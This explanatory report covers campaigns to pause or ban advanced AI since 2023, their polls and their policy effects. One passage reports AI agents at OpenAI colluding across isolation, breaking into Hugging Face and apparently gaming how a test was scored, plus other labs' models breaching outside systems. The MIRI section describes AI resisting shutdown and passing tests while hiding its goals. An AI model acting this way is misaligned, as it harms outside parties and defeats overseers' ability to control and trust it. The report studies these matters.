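# What Campaigns to Halt Advanced AI Have Achieved Since 2023: Public Opinion, Protest and Policy

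## What halt advocacy asks for and how to judge its effects

Halt advocacy is campaigning for a pause, moratorium or ban on developing the most advanced AI, on the grounds that such AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Campaigners target the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and the governments that could restrain them. The fear predates the campaigns, but according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), people in the AI safety movement had traditionally worked with laboratories and think tanks and were wary of public campaigning, partly because they wanted to be taken seriously. From 2023, some of them began appealing to the public and legislators through open letters, a book, street protests and draft laws.

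### Why some people want development to stop

The argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has set it out at length. Its researchers claim that nothing holds AI at the human level, because computers switch far faster than neurons and engineers can enlarge, copy and redesign them. They also claim that any system able to finish long, difficult tasks must in effect pursue goals and work around obstacles, including people who try to shut it down or change its goal. They argue that it would resist those people even without hatred or a survival instinct.

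Developers create a modern AI by running a training process that shapes a neural network, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and they understand little of what goes on inside the result. MIRI infers that they can train a system to behave well in tests without knowing what it would do if it had a real chance to take control. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure here could leave no chance to try again. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would take over resources that people need to live, and people would die as a side effect or because they might interfere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 treaty proposal, distinguishes this danger from the misuse of AI for surveillance or oppression, which humanity could probably survive.

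MIRI concludes from this that the halt must be worldwide. If a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, one careful company or one strict country would make little difference. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% without an aggressive policy response. They hold the high-doom view, which is the belief that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would very probably cause human extinction.

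Many people who take the risk seriously do not go so far. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom MIRI quotes, has spoken of a 10% chance within 20 years and, on another occasion, of more than 50%. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, rejects a halt altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI. He thinks safe AI is possible and calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Much of the disagreement is about whether developers can learn to control these systems while still building them.

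### Four demands

Regulation, slowdown, pause and prohibition are different things, and people who report on AI politics often run them together.

Regulation sets binding conditions on development, such as tests, audits and incident reports, but lets the work continue. Voluntary promises fall short of regulation because they are not binding. In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as including an instruction to "police yourselves".

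In a slowdown, development continues at a lower pace. Amodei proposes both a slowdown, through speed limits on AI that improves itself, and regulation, through legislation on risk assessment and auditing. Safety experts responded that his proposals would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

A pause is a temporary stop to some kinds of development that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) instead calls for a halt to training general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until developers can build them safely and under democratic control.

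A prohibition is a legal ban on developing a class of AI that is permanent or lasts until stated conditions are met. The prohibition proposed in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence was safe and strong public support for building it.

A conditional prohibition can closely resemble an open-ended pause, and PauseAI accepts that its pause might never end if the safety problem cannot be solved. The two differ more in which AI systems they would stop. Companies now sell models far above the threshold PauseAI set in 2024, whereas a ban on superintelligence would leave ordinary products alone unless regulators decided that they counted as superintelligence. Because of this difference, someone could reasonably support one proposal and oppose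 the other.

Legislators also combine the demands. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI, and create a regulator whose rules would end the pause. Trump has officially renamed AI as a whole "Super Intelligence", as reported in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). As a result, an American who hears a call to ban superintelligence may take it for a call to ban all AI.

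### Who asks for what

- MIRI asks for prohibition: a worldwide ban until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, with an "off switch" for frontier projects as the first step.
- The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked for a pause in 2023 and has asked for a prohibition since October 2025.
- The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, asked for none of the four in its 2023 statement.
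- PauseAI asks for a pause, by means of a treaty and an international agency that would approve large training runs.
- StopAI asks for permanent prohibition of all general-purpose AI at or above the level of GPT-4, and pursues it through non-violent civil resistance.
- ControlAI, which lobbies legislators, asks for a global prohibition of superintelligence in the United States but has asked for less in Britain.

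The Center for AI Safety's statement causes the most confusion. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center has since explained that it wanted to establish a consensus about the risk, whereas the pause letter called for a specific policy. A signature on the statement is therefore evidence of concern, but not of support for a halt.

PauseAI and StopAI are also easy to confuse. Both use a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. PauseAI wants to stop developers from training unsafe models above that threshold, while StopAI wants governments to destroy existing models above it and later lower the limit to 10^12.

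ControlAI varies its request by country. Canadian legislators who back its *Campaign Statement* call for an international regime to prohibit superintelligent AI. In Britain, the more than 100 parliamentary supporters of its campaign statement call for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". They should not be counted as supporters of a ban, although ControlAI later drafted a British bill containing one.

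### Main events, March 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter. On 29 March Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replies in TIME that the letter asks for too little.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement on extinction.
- November 2023: The British government hosts the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.
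- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, publish the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute launches its call for a prohibition, with signatories from Prince Harry to Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, as listed in Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).
- July 2026: AI agents at OpenAI break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.
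- September 2026: Sanders and Casar announce their bill on the 3rd and unveil it on the 23rd, the day the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are due to brief the UN Security Council. In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduces ControlAI's bill. Trump and the six companies sign their accord on the 29th.
- 20 October 2026: Protesters walk out in several US cities to demand a freeze on AI. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covers the San Francisco rally.
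- November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress. On the 21st PauseAI draws about 1,000 people to a rally for a moratorium.
- December 2026: Sanders calls AI a national emergency in the Senate on the 2nd. On the 5th hundreds march through London for controls on AI, a protest described by Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

### Five levels of effect

A list of events is little help in judging whether a campaign has succeeded, because a campaign can do well by one measure and fail by another. It is therefore useful to judge success separately at five levels.

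Attention is whether people notice the campaign, which shows up in press coverage, signatures and turnout at marches. Belief is what people think, for example whether AI might cause extinction or whether governments should ban superintelligence. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. Pollsters can find that a large majority supports a ban even if those people never think about AI when they vote, so widespread support is weak evidence of political pressure.

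Action is what people do as a result of campaigning. Citizens may join groups or write to representatives, legislators may sign statements or table bills, and companies may hold back products. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed a training run, which would count as action if campaigners contributed to the decision. Uptake means that a demand appears in a bill, law, official speech or international text.

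The last level is a binding law or treaty, which most uptake has not reached. Sobel's proposal is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Sanders plans to reintroduce the American bill in 2027.

Campaigners do not have to reach these levels in order. ControlAI's staff, for example, brief legislators in person, and could in principle persuade them to pass a law that most voters had never heard of.

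### What else was changing minds

Attribution means deciding how much of a change the advocacy caused and how much came from other events, such as the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI released it in November 2022, four months before the pause letter, and hundreds of millions of people have since formed a view of AI by using it or its successors. Any rise in concern after March 2023 may therefore be partly or wholly due to ChatGPT, which makes the effect of the advocacy hard to isolate.

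People also object to AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In his office's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders cited job losses and the power of billionaires. *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he added privacy and children's wellbeing in his December speech, while calling loss of human control the gravest risk. The London marchers objected to new data centres on environmental grounds. Irreplaceable's page for its October *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement among its partners. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes fears ranging from extinction to unemployment and cyberattacks, and reports the view that midterm voters were "unhappy about AI". Any of these concerns could explain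 such general unhappiness.

Warnings have also come from inside the industry. By September 2026, both Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for a slower pace (ABC News, *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday*, 2026). *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. Voters may well give these warnings more weight than those of protesters. But Altman and Amodei had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, so their warnings are not entirely separate from the advocacy.

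In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

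*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models entered real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave the models internet access. Meta and Google each acknowledged an incident of their own, according to *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026).

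These incidents are the strongest rival explanation for the politics of that autumn, but their effects cannot be neatly separated from the campaign's. Campaigners had spent three years telling legislators that developers might lose control of their systems, which may be why some legislators read a security breach as a sign of something worse. Campaigners also immediately cited the incidents in their arguments. ControlAI's Miotti (2026) wrote in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". If a result required both the breach and the campaign, assigning each a percentage of the credit means little. It is more useful to ask whether the result would have happened without the campaign.

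### Four tests of attribution

Timing is the easiest test to apply, but it more often rules out a cause than proves one. The Future of Life Institute released its 2025 call for a prohibition together with a poll in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe. The respondents had answered before the call appeared, so it cannot have persuaded them. Sanders and Casar announced their bill weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted, on the same day OpenAI released its new model, Astra. The date alone doesn't show what prompted the bill.

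Borrowed wording is better evidence of a campaign's influence. Sobel's bill clearly meets this test because ControlAI drafted the text. The link is less clear for Sanders and Casar's American bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the Future of Life Institute's definition requires AI that can outperform all humans at most of them, so whoever drafted the bill did not simply copy the institute's definition. Even copied text shows only where the words came from, and a legislator may have had other reasons for wanting them.

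Decision-makers' statements can supply those reasons. Sanders's office said in September that the bill "addresses these recent events", meaning the summer's incidents, and would hold companies to their own safety promises. That counts against giving campaigners the main credit, but it isn't conclusive, because politicians prefer to say that events moved them and seldom thank lobbyists in press releases. Campaigners have the opposite incentive, so their claims of influence also call for caution.

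The strongest test of a campaign's effect is to compare places or groups that saw more of it with those that saw less. In an experiment, researchers can show a warning to some people and withhold it from others. Outside experiments, analysts have to rely on rougher comparisons. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two ways of gaining parliamentary signatures. It attributes only about five to ten signatures to the more than 10,000 emails sent by British supporters, so most of the signatures must have come another way. Comparisons between legislators are less reliable because lobbyists choose whom to approach and politicians choose whether to meet them. Those who accept a briefing may already have been worried about AI.

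## The 2023 pause letter and the one-sentence extinction statement

The two open letters of spring 2023 allow a rough comparison between a campaign that makes a demand and one that does not. They came out about two months apart, dealt with the same technology and shared several prominent signatories. But only the pause letter asked anyone to stop, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed only the extinction statement.

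### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write common safety rules, with independent audits, to ensure systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Existing products could stay on sale and other AI research could continue. The letter's longer-term requests included a dedicated regulator, tracking of large stocks of computing power and legal liability for harm.

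The body of the letter never mentions extinction. It asks whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but it also asks about propaganda and the automation of jobs, so someone worried only about misinformation could have signed it in good conscience.

By 29 March the letter had more than 1,100 signatories, according to Kahn (2023), and by 5 May it had 27,565. They included Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on neural networks, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A few worked in the AI industry: Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy, who ran the smaller companies Stability AI and Conjecture, and at least three researchers at Google's laboratory DeepMind. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Elon Musk signed as head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, and did not announce his own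 AI company, xAI, until July.

The total number of signatures is less reliable than the list of famous signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the text spread on social media before its release date and that pranksters added false signatures. The institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

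Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected a voluntary pause, as O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (quoted in Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). His complaint was fair, because the letter gave no way to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. The institute later suggested measuring the computation used in a training run, but did not name a figure.

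The organisers' account of their aims shifted. On 31 March the institute's "central hope" was that the competing companies would pause and coordinate, though it also expected the letter to build political will for regulation. By mid-April its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, was putting the political aim first, saying in remarks carried by China Daily (2023) that a key goal was to "mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". In September he told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies. The letter failed completely in its original central aim, since no laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium, but its political success is much harder to judge.

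The best evidence of the pause letter's influence comes from Brussels. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the EU's AI Act wrote a letter that took note of the pause letter and asked for extra rules on powerful general-purpose AI. They shared the pause letter's call for political action, but they disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and did not ask for a pause. They also wrote that they had reconsidered their work because powerful AI was now in public use and improving rapidly, which suggests that ChatGPT and its successors influenced them at least as much as the letter did.

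The institute claimed other effects on weaker evidence. It noted that in the same week the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. But the group's president had signed the pause letter, so the complaint hardly shows that the letter persuaded anyone new. The institute also reported that UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, had used the letter to press governments on its ethical principles for AI, which predated the letter and are not a moratorium.

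### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. So did Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, Bill Gates, and Microsoft's chief technology and science officers. Geoffrey Hinton also signed, having just left Google, where he had avoided criticising companies. Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both the statement and the pause letter. Musk and Wozniak were not among the statement's signatories at its release, although two co-founders of xAI are now on the list. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that nobody from Meta's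 leadership had signed. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign either.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, kept the text short on purpose. He wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies, and thought a menu of 30 policies would dilute the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. He told the ABC's Vincent that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). By these standards the statement succeeded on the day it appeared, because the signatures were the result he wanted.

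### Why the weaker text won over company heads

The pause letter asked executives to hold back their next product without knowing whether their rivals would do the same. The Future of Life Institute believed that the laboratories might privately welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on. The extinction statement avoided this problem because it didn't commit anyone to act. Meyer took the cynical view that Altman and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, liked it for "avoiding any concrete actions" that could limit their options. Altman's stated objection to the first letter was about the pause, so he most likely changed his mind because the second didn't call for one.

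Other things had also changed between the two letters, so comparing them cannot show how much each change mattered. By late May the three company heads had met President Biden to discuss regulation, and Altman had told the Senate that the risks justified government intervention. They had already said so much in public that they had less to lose by signing. The Center also recruited signatories differently. It first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and the sentence then spread to the laboratories, where employees signed. The Center confirmed each signature by email or in person.

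The statement was so broad that no signatory could violate it. It does not name who must act, set a date or define success, and "global priority" could mean anything from a treaty to a research grant. A company head could sign it and still approve a larger training run. The pause letter was specific enough that a reporter could ask Tegmark six months later whether anyone had stopped. The statement also left out the pause letter's concerns about jobs, propaganda and the power of unelected technology executives, which many people found easier to believe than extinction.

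### How officials used the sentence in 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quickly shared the statement on Twitter and added, "The government is looking very carefully at this," according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that he had already met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement came out, and that their talks touched on existential threats.

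At London Tech Week in June, an interviewer asked Sunak whether he believed AI posed an existential risk. He talked first about jobs and misuse, then about dangers that "some would call existential" and others would compare to pandemics or nuclear war, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. The comparison echoes the extinction statement, but Sunak attributed it to other people.

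On 12 June the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told reporters that scientists had declared AI a threat on a par with nuclear war (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). "We must take those warnings seriously," he said, adding that they must not distract from the harm that digital platforms were already doing. *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023) connects the remark to the Center's statement. Guterres overstated the signatories' position, since they had asked for comparable priority and had not claimed that the dangers were equal. He also spoke in favour of an international agency like the one for atomic energy, an idea that Altman and two colleagues had proposed the week before the statement appeared.

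Two leaders read the whole sentence aloud that autumn. Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, did so in her annual address on 13 September, then proposed an expert panel like the one that advises governments on climate change. On 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023) quoted it in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* while announcing a state institute to test AI models. He said that when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously", which is the best evidence that the company heads' signatures mattered. Yet he also told the public not to lose sleep over the danger and declined to "rush to regulate", neither of which contradicted the sentence.

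The Center for AI Safety also claimed that the tone in Washington had changed. In its newsletter, it contrasted a White House press secretary's laughter at the idea of extinction earlier in the year with a new federal research plan that called for work on existential risk from AI. The White House published that plan on 23 May, a week before the extinction statement, so the statement could not have prompted the plan.

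### What Americans thought of the two requests

The think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed the US public about both ideas. It recruited respondents from an online panel and statistically adjusted the results to represent the adult population.

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults about a pause on some kinds of AI research. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. The question mentioned that some technology leaders had signed an open letter and that others disagreed, which may explain why support was lower than the 58–61% in earlier YouGov polls. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, while support did not vary by party. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause, and they outnumbered those who expected more harm than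 good by 48% to 31%.

On 2 and 3 June Rethink Priorities showed the Center's sentence to another 2,407 adults, of whom 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Support was eight points higher than for the pause, a small gap and only an approximate one because the two questions took different forms. Dropping the call for a pause therefore seems to have changed public support rather little, although the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the version without it.

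Despite the agreement with the statement, 68% of respondents in the June survey said that in daily life they worried only a little or not at all about AI's effects. Half put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 15% or less, and the most common answer was around 1%. When the April survey asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support particular policies to act on it.

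The two surveys also give a crude test of whether the sentence frightened people. Rethink Priorities calculated that a randomly chosen person in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen person in April, where 50% would mean no change. The June interviews took place three or four days after the sentence's release, so they would have missed any slower effect. Nobody had asked Americans about the sentence before its release, so the 59% cannot show that it persuaded anyone.

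Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* surveyed 1,101 new respondents and asked them to explain their answers. It sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and an explanation could fall into more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
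| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

These percentages are shares of the people who disagreed, and the researchers did not adjust the sample to match the population. The 23.4% who rejected the extinction claim were about 80 people, and the 8.8% who trusted in human control were about 30. Rethink Priorities' press release *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) gives 7.9% for "not yet", but in the full analysis that figure is the share who combined "not yet" with "other priorities".

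Among those who disagreed with the statement, 43.3% of the younger people and 27.8% of the older ones thought that other problems mattered more, and they often named climate change. Many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, though Rethink Priorities pointed out that they might still support action to reduce the risk from AI. The comparison may therefore have reduced agreement with the statement, although only an experiment with different wordings could confirm that. People who trusted humans to control AI often assumed that a computer does only what its programmers tell it. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that people's explanations may be justifications they thought of afterwards, so correcting this mistake would not necessarily change their minds.

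### The charge of hype

Critics said both letters exaggerated what AI could do and so helped the companies that sell it. The Future of Life Institute replied that existing systems could already match people at many tasks. It expected AI with general human abilities soon and admitted it might be wrong, but thought the possible consequences too serious to ignore.

The accusation did more damage to the one-sentence statement, because people who sold AI had signed it. Meyer wrote that it "bigs up the perceived power of the technology", and Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* made a similar complaint. Some readers suspected the companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. The linguist Emily Bender, whose work the pause letter cites in its first footnote, wanted attention on the harm companies were already doing, "not abt Skynet",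 the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Hendrycks answered that nobody was accusing GPT-4 of threatening human survival, and that society could deal with present harms and prepare for later ones at the same time. Within days the Center had also endorsed several proposals from researchers working on present harms, including legal liability for developers.

Commercial motives are plausible for the executives but much less so for Hinton, who had given up a job at Google, or for professors with nothing to sell. The pause letter is also hard to explain as advertising, since it asked companies not to build their next product.

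### Later verdicts

People who took part have mostly judged the sentence favorably. One signatory later called it the most important statement on AI risk so far, and still showed it on a slide in almost every talk to business leaders and officials. The signatory argued that it had made extinction a respectable subject, as ChatGPT had done for powerful AI. This is an interested party's opinion, but it fits how Sunak and von der Leyen used the text. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety described both letters as groundwork for the Future of Life Institute's new call for a prohibition, which it praised for combining a consensus about risk with a demand for action.

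Tegmark said the pause failed because executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". His institute's letter had already described an "out-of-control race" in March, which was a good reason to doubt that AI labs would stop on request. Only the letter's fallback, a moratorium imposed by governments, addressed that problem.

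## The campaign by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI, from a Time essay to a book

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, did not sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for far too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, his reply in TIME on 29 March 2023, called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would close the big computer clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. He thought making superintelligence safe could easily take 30 years.

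Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster. He also argued that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war if that reduced the risk of large training runs.

### How officials and the press received the essay

The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the essay with Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). He first asked about the pause letter, and she pointed to the administration's existing principles for AI and a "comprehensive process". He then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked.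 She repeated that there was a comprehensive process, the same answer she had given about the milder letter.

Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* and Business Insider reported Yudkowsky's demands seriously. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* treated the exchange as comedy about a "robot apocalypse", and Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, led with the laugh. MIRI's later account was more favorable. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, wrote that the essay was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and had prompted "some concerned questioning" at the White House. The readership claim, if right, is good evidence that the essay drew attention, but "concerned questioning" is a generous description of the exchange in the transcript.

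People close to the cause were divided over Yudkowsky's essay. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, some feared that it would alienate people who took the risk seriously but still wanted to use AI. One reader tested this by sending the essay to four friends outside the field. One friend wanted to slow AI drastically, while another wanted safeguards but found the essay overwrought.

The airstrike passage caused the sharpest dispute. Its defenders said it treated AI like nuclear proliferation, and cited Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, neither of which led to war. A critic answered that neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. Another thought the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%. Much of the case for Yudkowsky's remedy depends on that estimate,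 and few experts put it as high as he does.

### Why MIRI chose bluntness

From 2000 to about 2022, MIRI worked mainly on technical research into building such AI safely, according to MIRI (2025). In its 2024 strategy update, it ranked policy and communications above research. Stewart says this was because its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to stop.

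MIRI (2024) then published a communications strategy whose stated objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In MIRI's view, lawmakers trade concessions until a strong bill becomes a weak one, and a weak law would not prevent extinction. It concludes that lawmakers will pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understand that superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children". On this view, a moderate message could win more votes, but for a law too weak to prevent extinction.

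Another reason was that MIRI believed many people at more cautious organisations agreed with it in private but diluted the message in public, so few people were stating the position candidly. It also thought that audiences had grown numb to political calculation and would notice its absence. It accepted that it might be "discounted or uninvited in the short term" as a result.

MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff, along with the advisers they trust, especially those with a background in national security. It also wanted to reach the public, because elected politicians follow voters, but it did not expect to convince most AI experts. It left protests to others, hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, and planned a short book for general readers.

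### The book

Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, on 16 September 2025. In it they make MIRI's case to general readers that nobody can choose what a superintelligence built with current techniques would want, and that it would kill everyone. They tell one such extinction as a story, then explain what survival would take. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) maps their argument claim by claim. It finds that, compared with their case for the danger, Yudkowsky and Soares argue "far less fully" that a treaty is the best way to avoid catastrophe and that governments must enact it now.

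The book reached the New York Times bestseller list of 5 October 2025. MIRI's posts list it at number eight in hardcover nonfiction and number seven on the combined list. These rankings compare it with other books in a single week, so they do not show how many copies it sold or who bought them. By June 2026 it was also available in seven other languages, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

MIRI collected endorsements from well outside its usual circle. Its *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* newsletter lists the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church as endorsers, and on Penguin's page for the book, the actor Stephen Fry urges people to wake up. In MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a staff member admitted underestimating how many people would publicly back a book with such a blunt title.

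Some endorsers praise the book without supporting a halt. On Yudkowsky and Soares's website, Suzanne Spaulding, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, says the issue "demands" attention, and the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the book sober and readable. Max Tegmark, who calls it the most important book of the decade, was already campaigning for a halt.

Wikipedia's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarises the main reviews, which were sharply divided. In The Guardian, David Shariatmadari praised the book's clarity and found its conclusions "hard to swallow", but thought that people concerned for the future had a duty to read it. The New Yorker listed it among the year's best books. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual and said reading it was like being trapped with students on their first mushroom trip. New Scientist's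 Jacob Aron found the arguments "superficially appealing but fatally flawed", in a summary quoted on Mantic's *Will Yudkowsky and Soares' book get on the NYT bestseller list*.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a more technical attack in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have an interest in the matter, since they work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Readers on the forum LessWrong had already argued about whether predictions of doom are unfalsifiable, in comments on MIRI's communications strategy. Yudkowsky usually responds that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. One reader thought this reversed the normal pattern in forecasting, and another replied that scientists can project the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. The climate comparison only partly supports Yudkowsky's defence,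 because scientists can check climate models against past data, while nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

There is little sign that the book changed any politician's mind. Steve Bannon, the former Trump aide, called it a must-read, according to MIRI, and a month after publication he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition. But he holds no office, and his praise does not show that the book changed his view. Senator Bernie Sanders, who later proposed a ban in Congress, held a public forum on the existential threat of AI in April 2026. MIRI reported the event approvingly, but it credited a "litany of experts' warnings" and did not claim that the book had influenced him.

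### The draft treaty

In May 2025 MIRI's governance researchers compared four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and judged that all but one carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In the exception, the world builds an off switch for AI development and then uses it. Six months later the team published a draft of the agreement this would require, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

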